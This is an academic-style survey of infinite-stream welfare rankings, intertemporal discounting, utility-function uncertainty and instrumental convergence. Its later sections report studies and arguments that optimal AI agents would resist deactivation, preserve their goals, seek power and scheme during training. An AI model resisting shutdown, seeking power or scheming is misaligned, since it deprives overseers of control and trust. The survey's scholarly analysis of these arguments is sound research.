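Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no function W from streams to real numbers, continuous or not, satisfies both finite anonymity and strong Pareto, even if well-being can only be 0 or 1. Such a function would require uncountably many non-overlapping intervals of positive length on the number line, which can contain only countably many.

1. List the fractions between 0 and 1 as q₁, q₂, q₃, …. For each real number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the stream in which generation n has 1 if qₙ is less than r, and 0 otherwise.
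2. Let x⁺(r) be the same stream with one of its 0s raised to 1. By strong Pareto, W(x⁺(r)) is greater than W(x(r)), so there is a gap between the two numbers.
3. Take a larger number s. Every generation with 1 in x(r) also has 1 in x(s), and so do infinitely many others. A swap of two generations can move the extra 1 in x⁺(r) to one of those others, if it isn't there already. Then x(s) is at least as good for everyone and better for some, so W(x(s)) is greater than W(x⁺(r)).
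4. The gaps for different values of r therefore never overlap. Each gap contains a fraction, so there must be at least as many fractions as real numbers between 0 and 1. Georg Cantor proved that there are not.

An agent who satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms for gambles over endless streams has a utility function for those streams, so she must violate finite anonymity or strong Pareto.

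Under weaker Pareto conditions, a numerical social welfare function sometimes exists. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, require a stream to be better if it is worse for no generation and better for all but finitely many. They prove that some function satisfies this condition and finite anonymity if and only if the possible levels of well-being contain no subset ordered like the integers, with neither a lowest nor a highest member. Such a function therefore exists when the levels are 1, 2, 3, …, but not when they are all the real numbers between 0 and 1, which include the subset …, ¼, ⅓, ½, ⅔, ¾, ….

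For the levels 1, 2, 3, …, Dubey and Laguzzi's function ranks a stream higher if fewer generations are at level 1. It breaks ties by the number at level 2, then level 3, and stops at the first level that infinitely many generations occupy. The ranking is stationary and doesn't change under any permutation of generations, finite or infinite. But it ranks (1, 5, 1, 5, …) and (1, 1, 1, 1, …) equally, since both leave infinitely many generations at the lowest level, so raising half of all generations from level 1 to level 5 doesn't count as an improvement.

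### A ranking nobody can describe

A planner without a utility function might still have a complete ranking. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that some complete and transitive ranking satisfies finite anonymity and strong Pareto. He began with an incomplete ranking, on which x is better than y if some finite rearrangement of x is better than y for some generations and worse for none. He then used the axiom of choice to extend this ranking to all pairs, as Pruss later did for gambles.

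Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, shows that this reliance is unavoidable. If well-being can take any value from 0 to 1, a complete ranking that satisfies finite anonymity and even weak Pareto is never measurable, which means that the set of pairs it ranks one way has no well-defined probability. No such ranking exists in the version of set theory that Robert Solovay described in 1970, in which every set of real numbers is measurable. That version lacks the full axiom of choice but keeps a weaker form that is enough for nearly all of economics. Zame also shows that no one can prove from the standard axioms that a particular ranking defined by a formula satisfies both finite anonymity and weak Pareto.

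Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, which works even when well-being can only be 0 or 1. Any endless list of dates defines two streams. The first gives 1 to the generations from the first date up to the second, from the third up to the fourth, and so on, and the second gives 1 to the generations in the remaining intervals between dates. All other generations get 0. A list belongs to a collection N if the ordering ranks its second stream higher. Deleting the first date swaps the two streams, apart from one lost interval, so if a list is in N, the shortened list is not. Lauwers shows that deleting suitable dates can also turn a list outside N into one inside it. Mathematicians call a collection with this property non-Ramsey, and its existence doesn't follow from the axioms of set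 theory without the axiom of choice.

Zame also claims, incorrectly, that an anonymous ranking can strictly rank almost no pairs of streams. *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams* (Greinecker and Nielsen, 2025) describes one that strictly ranks almost all of them. Zame showed that two sets each have inner measure zero and wrongly inferred that their union does too. The error doesn't affect his other theorems.

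In Greinecker and Nielsen's ranking, two streams tie only if one is a finite rearrangement of the other. The ranking must therefore put (1, 0, 1, 0, …) strictly above or strictly below (0, 1, 0, 1, …), although nothing seems to favour either. An agent with this ranking would have infinitely many arbitrary preferences. If the purpose of anonymity was to avoid arbitrary preferences, a complete ranking of this kind defeats it. A separate problem is that nobody can write the ranking down.

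### Koopmans on impatience

The problem of continuity also underlies a well-known argument for discounting. *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (Koopmans 1960) postulates stationarity, continuity, sensitivity to what happens in the first period, independence between periods, and the existence of a best and a worst programme. Although none of these postulates is about impatience, together they imply that for large classes of utility functions, though not all, an agent would rather have the better of two bundles of goods now and the worse one next period than the reverse.

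With a stronger independence postulate, the value of a stream has the discounted form

(1 − α)·[u(x₁) + αu(x₂) + α²u(x₃) + …],

where α is strictly between 0 and 1. Stationarity explains the constant factor α, and continuity explains why it is below 1. If every generation counted equally, a tiny gain for all of them would raise the total by an infinite amount. Continuity requires the effect of such a gain to be small, so the weights 1, α, α², … must have a finite sum. The argument is therefore no stronger than the continuity axiom, which, as Diamond's result shows, conflicts with equal treatment by itself once we accept strong Pareto.

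Koopmans said he would have preferred neutrality on ethical grounds. In his 1975 Nobel lecture he described denying distant generations a permanently higher level of consumption as "Perhaps a pity, but not a sin." Lauwers replies with the example of a forest. If n generations live frugally at 0.1 and the next n cut trees at full capacity and live at 1, the forest dies and everyone afterwards has 0. If each generation cuts only what grows back, all have 0.25 for ever. With n = 57 and α = 0.9862, a discount rate of about 1.4 per cent per generation, destroying the forest is worth about 0.30 and the sustainable plan 0.25, so a discounting planner prefers to destroy the forest.

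In 1996, Graciela Chichilnisky proposed combining the discounted sum with a term for the long-run level of well-being. If each gets half the weight, the destructive plan is worth about 0.15 and the sustainable one 0.25. This protects the distant future, but the discounted part still gives earlier generations more weight than later ones.

Kenneth Arrow gave a reason for discounting that doesn't depend on continuity. Suppose that a sacrifice by the first generation would bring a small benefit to every later one. Without discounting, the total benefit exceeds any finite loss, so the first generation should give up almost everything. Arrow thought this demand was wrong. His objection is a serious one, but it concerns how much anyone may be asked to sacrifice. A planner could accept a limit on sacrifices without believing that people matter less because they live later.

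### Shifting a population through space

In an infinite space, symmetry can also conflict with weak Pareto. Pruss extends his theorem about gambles to populations with an example that doesn't need the axiom of choice. Suppose that people live at every point of an endless grid, and that well-being always increases towards the east but stays below some limit. If the whole pattern shifts one step west, each person gets what their eastern neighbour had. As with the tickets in the integer lottery, everyone does better, so weak Pareto favours the shifted pattern, while strong invariance under shifts requires indifference. Without the limit, each person could gain a full unit, and a planner who insisted on invariance would have to reject even the weak principle that it is better for everyone to gain at least some fixed amount.

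The example assumes that people stay where they are while well-being moves. If instead each person moves one step west and keeps the same well-being, the resulting map is the same, but nobody has gained. This is closer to Leibniz's example of moving the whole world. A planner who cares about people could rank the first change as an improvement and be indifferent to the second. But she would have to know who is at each place as well as how much well-being is there, so her ranking would no longer treat people as interchangeable.

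### Letting order or location matter

Several rules rank streams without discounting by comparing them over longer and longer periods. Zame defines three:

- Overtaking: x is better than y if, from some date on, the total so far for x exceeds the total for y by at least some fixed positive amount.
- Long-run average: x is better if the same is true of the averages per generation.
- Patient limit: x is better if its discounted sum is higher for every discount factor close enough to 1.

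| First stream | Second stream | Overtaking | Long-run average | Patient limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0, … (repeating) | 0, 0, 0, 1, … (repeating) | First | First | First |
| 1, 0, 0, 0, … (then always 0) | 0, 0, 0, 0, … (always 0) | First | Neither | First |
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … (repeating) | 0, 1, 0, 1, … (repeating) | Neither | Neither | First |
| 1, 0, 0, 0, … (then always 0) | 0, 1, 0, 0, … (then always 0) | Neither | Neither | First |

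The long-run average violates strong Pareto in the second row, because one generation's gain doesn't change an average over infinitely many generations. The last row shows that the patient limit doesn't treat generations equally, although Zame lists all three rules as doing so. For every discount factor δ below 1, δ is greater than δ², so the rule prefers a benefit to generation 1 over the same benefit to generation 2.

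Overtaking does better, but Goodman and Lederman object that it depends on the order in which we count people. In the first row, three out of four people do well in the first stream. If we listed the same people in a different order, with three of those who do well in the second stream for every one who does well in the first, the second stream would overtake the first. We can order generations by date, but Ramsey argued that dates shouldn't matter. If infinitely many people live at the same time, there isn't even a natural order.

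A planner could use their locations instead. Hayden Wilkinson has defended adding up well-being over larger and larger regions of space and time. Pruss suggests that his own grid example supports the view that location may be morally significant, which he associates with a 2020 paper by Adam Jonsson and Martin Peterson. Wilkinson's rule gives the right answer about the grid, since the shift raises the total in every region. But under this rule, rearranging people without changing how any of their lives go can make the world better or worse. In an infinite population, moving the happy people closer together could raise their share of each large region from a half to three quarters.

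*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) takes a related approach using hyperreal numbers, which include infinite and infinitely small quantities. Basu and Mitra's proof doesn't apply here because it requires values to be ordinary real numbers. The theory keeps the Pareto condition but gives up invariance under infinite permutations. It would need much more development to fit the spacetime of relativity.

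Lauwers describes a construction that shows how arbitrary the close cases can be. A free ultrafilter classes every set of dates as either large or small, and one stream ranks above another if its running total is higher on a large set of dates. The running total of (1, 0, 1, 0, …) is higher than that of (0, 1, 0, 1, …) at odd dates and equal to it at even dates. The first stream is therefore better if the odd dates count as large, and the two are equal if the even dates do. Nothing about the generations determines which set should count as large, and a free ultrafilter is another object that nobody can construct explicitly.

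### Giving up Pareto or completeness

A planner who insists on anonymity under all permutations can give up the Pareto condition and, for example, judge a stream by its lowest level of well-being or, if there is no lowest level, by the greatest number that no generation falls below. The stream (1, ½, ⅓, ¼, …) then ties with (0, 0, 0, …), although every generation is better off in the first. Lauwers suggests using such a rule only to narrow down the options, then using a second rule to choose among those that remain. In 1978, John Ferejohn and Talbot Page similarly proposed using principles of fairness to rule out gross inequities before discounting. This two-step procedure is sensible, but the second step has to bring back either discounting or one of the other difficulties.

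Goodman and Lederman keep strong Pareto and weak invariance under all permutations, and give up completeness. On their ranking, one distribution is at least as good as another if the differences for each person add up to zero or more, or to positive infinity, in whatever order we add them. They prove that no ranking satisfying strong Pareto, weak invariance and a third condition, Quasi-Independence, can compare more pairs when each distribution contains only finitely many levels of well-being. Quasi-Independence requires that averaging two distributions with the same third one, person by person, never reverses their ranking. It excludes some ways of giving priority to equality, so egalitarians may reject it.

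The resulting ranking doesn't cover any change in which infinitely many people gain and infinitely many lose. It can't be used to compare the two streams in the first row of the table, or even to evaluate a policy that would help 999,999 people in every million and harm the other one. Anyone who finds it obvious that such a policy could be an improvement has to let the ranking depend on order or location.

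Even so, giving up completeness fits the symmetry between w and v better than indifference does. The planner has no preference between w and v, or between w⁻ and v, although w is better than w⁻. Each stream is better for infinitely many people, so, as with the careers in law and music, she has reasons on both sides and no impartial way to weigh them. She therefore need not be indifferent between w and v, even though swapping neighbours turns one into the other.

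She also has to remember which streams she has already turned down. Otherwise, she could give up w for v and later give up v for w⁻. Each exchange is permissible on its own, but together they leave generation 1 worse off than at the start and nobody better off.

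## Spreading probability evenly over utility functions

The planner who compares infinite streams is sure that well-being matters and unsure only how to rank distributions of it. Someone could also be unsure what matters at all. If she has no reason to favour one utility function over another, then by the principle of indifference she should give each the same probability. An observer who wants to predict an agent with unknown goals can apply the same principle to that agent's utility function.

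### An agent who doesn't know what to value

Suppose there are finitely many outcomes, and every candidate utility function assigns them numbers between 0 and 1 on a common scale. The agent's probabilities over these functions are permutation-invariant if rearranging a function's numbers among the outcomes never makes it more or less probable. Such an agent is indifferent to everything:

1. Take any two outcomes x and y. For each candidate function, another equally probable one has the numbers for x and y exchanged.
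2. Averaged over all the candidates, x and y therefore have the same utility. Since this holds for every pair, all outcomes have the same average, m.
3. A gamble that yields the outcomes with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ has an expected utility of p₁m + … + pₙm = m.

For example, if the candidates give three outcomes the numbers 1, 0.5 and 0 in all six possible orders, each outcome averages 0.5. This is the same total indifference that results from requiring invariance under every permutation of outcomes. To have a goal, the agent needs some reason to think that one outcome is better than another, and symmetry can't provide that reason. But an agent who is sure that she values apples, and so doesn't spread her probabilities in this way, has made no mistake.

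The uncertain agent does have a preference if she expects to learn what is valuable before making her final choice. Suppose she regards the outcomes' utilities as independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Any one outcome then has an expected utility of 1/2, but the better of two has an expected utility of 2/3, so she would rather keep two options open than commit to one.

### Armstrong's permutation argument

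An agent with only two candidate functions faces a different problem, because each function has its own arbitrary unit. Suppose Dana is choosing a career and is 60 per cent confident in the function u and 40 per cent confident in v.

| Career | u | v | v in a larger unit | Average using v | Average using v in a larger unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Painting | 7 | 70 | 7 | 32.2 | 7 |
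| Farming | 0 | 100 | 10 | 40 | 4 |

The two versions of v represent the same preferences, but Dana should farm according to one average and paint according to the other.

Stuart Armstrong (2017), in *A permutation argument for comparing utility functions*, begins with the case in which the two functions are mirror images and equally probable. Nothing then distinguishes them, so the agent should give them equal weight. This doesn't cover Dana's 60–40 split, but a further argument does:

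1. Rescale the functions so that they contain the same numbers, here 10, 7 and 0. They now differ only in which career gets which number.
2. Imagine three prizes worth 10, 7 and 0, and a single utility function that assigns those values to them.
3. If u is right, nursing leads to the best prize. If v is right, farming does. Dana's uncertainty about her values has become uncertainty about which career leads to which prize.
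4. That is ordinary uncertainty about facts, so she maximises expected utility. Nursing is worth 6, painting 7 and farming 4, and she should paint.

A commenter suspected that Armstrong was drawing a conclusion from too few assumptions, and that the answer might depend on how one first matched careers with prizes. Armstrong replied, correctly, that every matching gives the same recommendation, since renaming the prizes doesn't change nursing's 60 per cent chance of the best one. But the argument assumes that the best career matters as much if v is right as if u is. Someone could hold that the choice of career is ten times as important if v is right. We can't tell whether that is so from Dana's preferences among gambles under each function.

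Armstrong has also proposed more general conditions for comparing utility functions. His symmetry condition makes the labels of the options irrelevant. His cloning condition lets the agent delete an option that has the same utility as another under every candidate function. Suppose u gives 1 to one option and 0 to nine others, while v gives 1 to five of those nine and 0 to the rest. No permutation of the options turns u into v. But deleting duplicates leaves three options, with the values 1, 0, 0 under u and 0, 1, 0 under v, so the permutation argument applies. Equalising the variance of the two functions over all ten options would violate the cloning condition, because u would get five-thirds the weight of v.

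The conditions don't determine how to scale the functions when there are no duplicates to delete and the numbers don't match. Suppose the values under u and v are 1 and 0 for nursing, 0 and 1 for farming, and 0.1 and 0.5 for painting. Dana could rescale the functions to have the same range, or the same largest gap between neighbouring values. Labels and duplicates don't affect either method. With 60 per cent confidence in u, she should be a nurse by the first method and a farmer by the second. The first method also depends on which options she lists. If she added an impossible career with a value of −9 under v and 0 under u, the range of v would grow tenfold and its weight would fall to a tenth of what it was.

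### Predicting an agent with unknown goals

An observer can sometimes predict what an agent will do without knowing what the agent wants. Suppose one act leads to outcome a, and another lets the agent choose between b and c. If the observer regards the three utilities as independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so the second act is best with probability 2/3. If the second act offered n outcomes instead of two, the probability would be n/(n + 1).

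Researchers use this reasoning to predict the behaviour of artificial agents. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. This is called the instrumental convergence thesis.

Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a general theorem of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021). Their agents move among finitely many states and receive a reward that depends on the state they are in. The orbit of a reward function contains every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. For example, an agent might have to choose between shutting down for good and entering a room with two states, where it can stay in whichever it likes. It cares about its long-run average reward, so only the final state counts. If the rewards are 3 for being shut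 down and 1 and 0 for the two states in the room, it shuts down. Of the six ways to assign these three rewards, two favour shutting down and four favour the room.

The theorem doesn't require independent rewards. Suppose that acts A and B lead to separate parts of the environment, and that swapping some pairs of states turns everything the agent could do after B into something it could do after A. Then for any reward function, at least as many members of its orbit favour A as favour B. If a member makes B strictly better, swapping the rewards of the paired states makes A strictly better, because A now offers everything B offered before, and B offers only some of what A offered. The swap turns different members into different members, so each member that favours B is matched with its own member that favours A.

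In Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost stays on a "game over" screen forever, while a surviving player can reach thousands of other lasting situations. Most reassignments of rewards therefore favour staying alive. Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal agents would generally prevent people from deactivating them, and conjecture that such agents would also accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They measure an agent's power in a state by the average value of the best it could do from there, the same calculation that gave 1/2 for one outcome and 2/3 for a choice of two.

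An agent that gets its highest reward from being shut down is just as rational as the others in its orbit, even though the theorem shows that such goals are in the minority when we count every reassignment once. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this way of counting is an extra assumption, because some reward functions are more likely than others and designers usually try to specify good ones. They also proved their results only for agents that choose optimally. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) later extended the theory to learned policies.

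### What counts as one outcome

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests the instrumental convergence thesis on a superintelligent agent called Sia. He assumes that her utilities for different possible worlds are independent, have the same mean, and are spread symmetrically around it. In any single decision, however complicated, she is as likely to prefer act A to act B as the reverse. If her utilities are also normally distributed with equal variance, and there are three or more acts, the one most likely to be best overall is the one that leaves least to chance. This is because an act with many possible results averages many independent utilities, so its expected utility is rarely extreme.

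Gallow objects that formal work on the thesis often describes outcomes too coarsely, leaving out how the agent reached them. Suppose Sia can keep her present desires and then choose between prizes a and b, or adopt new desires that will make her take a. If she cares only about the prize, she has an even chance of preferring to keep her desires and is otherwise indifferent. If she may also care whether her desires change, she compares one outcome (changed desires and a) with the better of two (her old desires and either prize). When the utilities are identically distributed, she still tends to keep her desires, with probability 2/3, but she now prefers to change them under a third of her possible utility functions. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve her goals at all.

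Gallow also finds that Sia tends to favour acts that may lead to more choices later. This tendency can lead her to risk death. In one of his examples, she can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. Each time she survives, she gets the same choice again. If she commits to a complete plan at the start, she will probably play, because most of the available plans begin with a round of roulette. Gallow concludes that the thesis contains some truth but gives at best weak support to the claim that a superintelligence would probably cause a catastrophe.

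Dividing up the outcomes differently can also reverse the prediction about shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave. Each state involves something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has ten states and the room has two, and the agent can stay in any of them, Dreamland contains the best state with probability 10/12.

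Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If most agents would enter Dreamland, designers could remove the danger by offering it to them. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that Dreamland's states are much alike and value them about equally, then counting states is a poor way to predict what agents do. The second answer is more plausible, because two ways of counting sheep are more alike than counting sheep and running a factory, so an agent will probably value them more similarly. A permutation-invariant distribution can't reflect this, because it treats every pair of outcomes alike. In the original example, if b and c were certain to have the same utility, the probability that the second act is best would fall from 2/3 to 1/2.

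### What symmetry leaves open

Accepting permutation invariance doesn't always settle which of two acts an agent will probably choose. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, considers every permutation-invariant distribution that rules out no utility function and gives probability zero to complete indifference. An agent has more power, in his sense, if she can bring about a wider range of lotteries over outcomes. If one act makes available every lottery that another does and some more, she is more likely to choose it under every such distribution. But he proves that no ranking of all situations by power can predict choices in this way.

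His proof compares two kinds of power an agent could have over, say, four outcomes. With a veto, she excludes one outcome and gets each of the others with probability 1/3. With a boost, she raises one outcome's probability to 1/2 and gets each of the others with probability 1/6.

| Utility function | Value of the veto | Value of the boost |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome is worth 0 and the others 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
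| One outcome is worth 1 and the others 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent who is easy to please wants the veto, and one who is hard to please wants the boost. A permutation-invariant distribution can put almost all its probability on either kind of agent, so an observer who knows only that the distribution is permutation-invariant can't predict which one the agent will choose.

Tarsney thinks the thesis is more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with that ability, so most agents would want it unless getting it required too great a sacrifice or they already expected to do very well without it. An agent can have absolute power without making others powerless. In a group of friends who would each accept anyone else's choice of pizza toppings, everyone has absolute power over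 the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way. Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real artificial agents will resemble random draws.

Thorstad argues that they won't. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a utility function that favours robbery, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have had it. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options greatly increases the number of permutations that favour crime, without making him any more likely to commit a crime. In his view, it likewise wouldn't be just luck if a superintelligent agent with a reasonable capacity for moral learning preferred shutdown to harming people. This is a good objection to counting permutations, but it assumes something about what training would teach the agent, and the counting argument doesn't settle that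 either way.

The same issue arises for Joe Carlsmith's less formal counting argument about scheming, which is when an AI system behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. On this argument, many different goals would give a system a reason to scheme, while good behaviour without scheming requires fairly specific ones, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply with a parallel argument about arithmetic. There are 100 million pairs of numbers with up to four digits, and researchers trained a neural network to add them using only 992 examples. Almost every function that fits those examples gets most other sums wrong, so by the same reasoning the network should have failed on new problems, but it learned to add. Belrose and Pope conclude that training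 is nothing like drawing a function at random, and that both arguments misuse the principle of indifference.

Carlsmith prefers to argue more loosely that, since there are many ways to become a schemer, the possibility deserves substantial weight until we have some reason to dismiss it. Belrose and Pope think the arithmetic example refutes this looser argument too, but that seems too strong. Before anyone had trained such networks, it would have been reasonable to take the risk of failure seriously, and the evidence that later removed this concern was about arithmetic rather than goals.

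The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* compares the problem to Bertrand's question about random chords, which has no answer until someone specifies how to draw the chord. A commenter replied that goals friendly to people would be rare under almost any sampling method that didn't build them in. The post's author answered with an example from biology. Only a tiny fraction of the possible DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution produces legs easily. Nobody knows yet how hard it is to design a training process that selects as reliably for not killing people. The author still accepts counting arguments as some evidence, but gives them less weight the further they are from how developers train AI systems.
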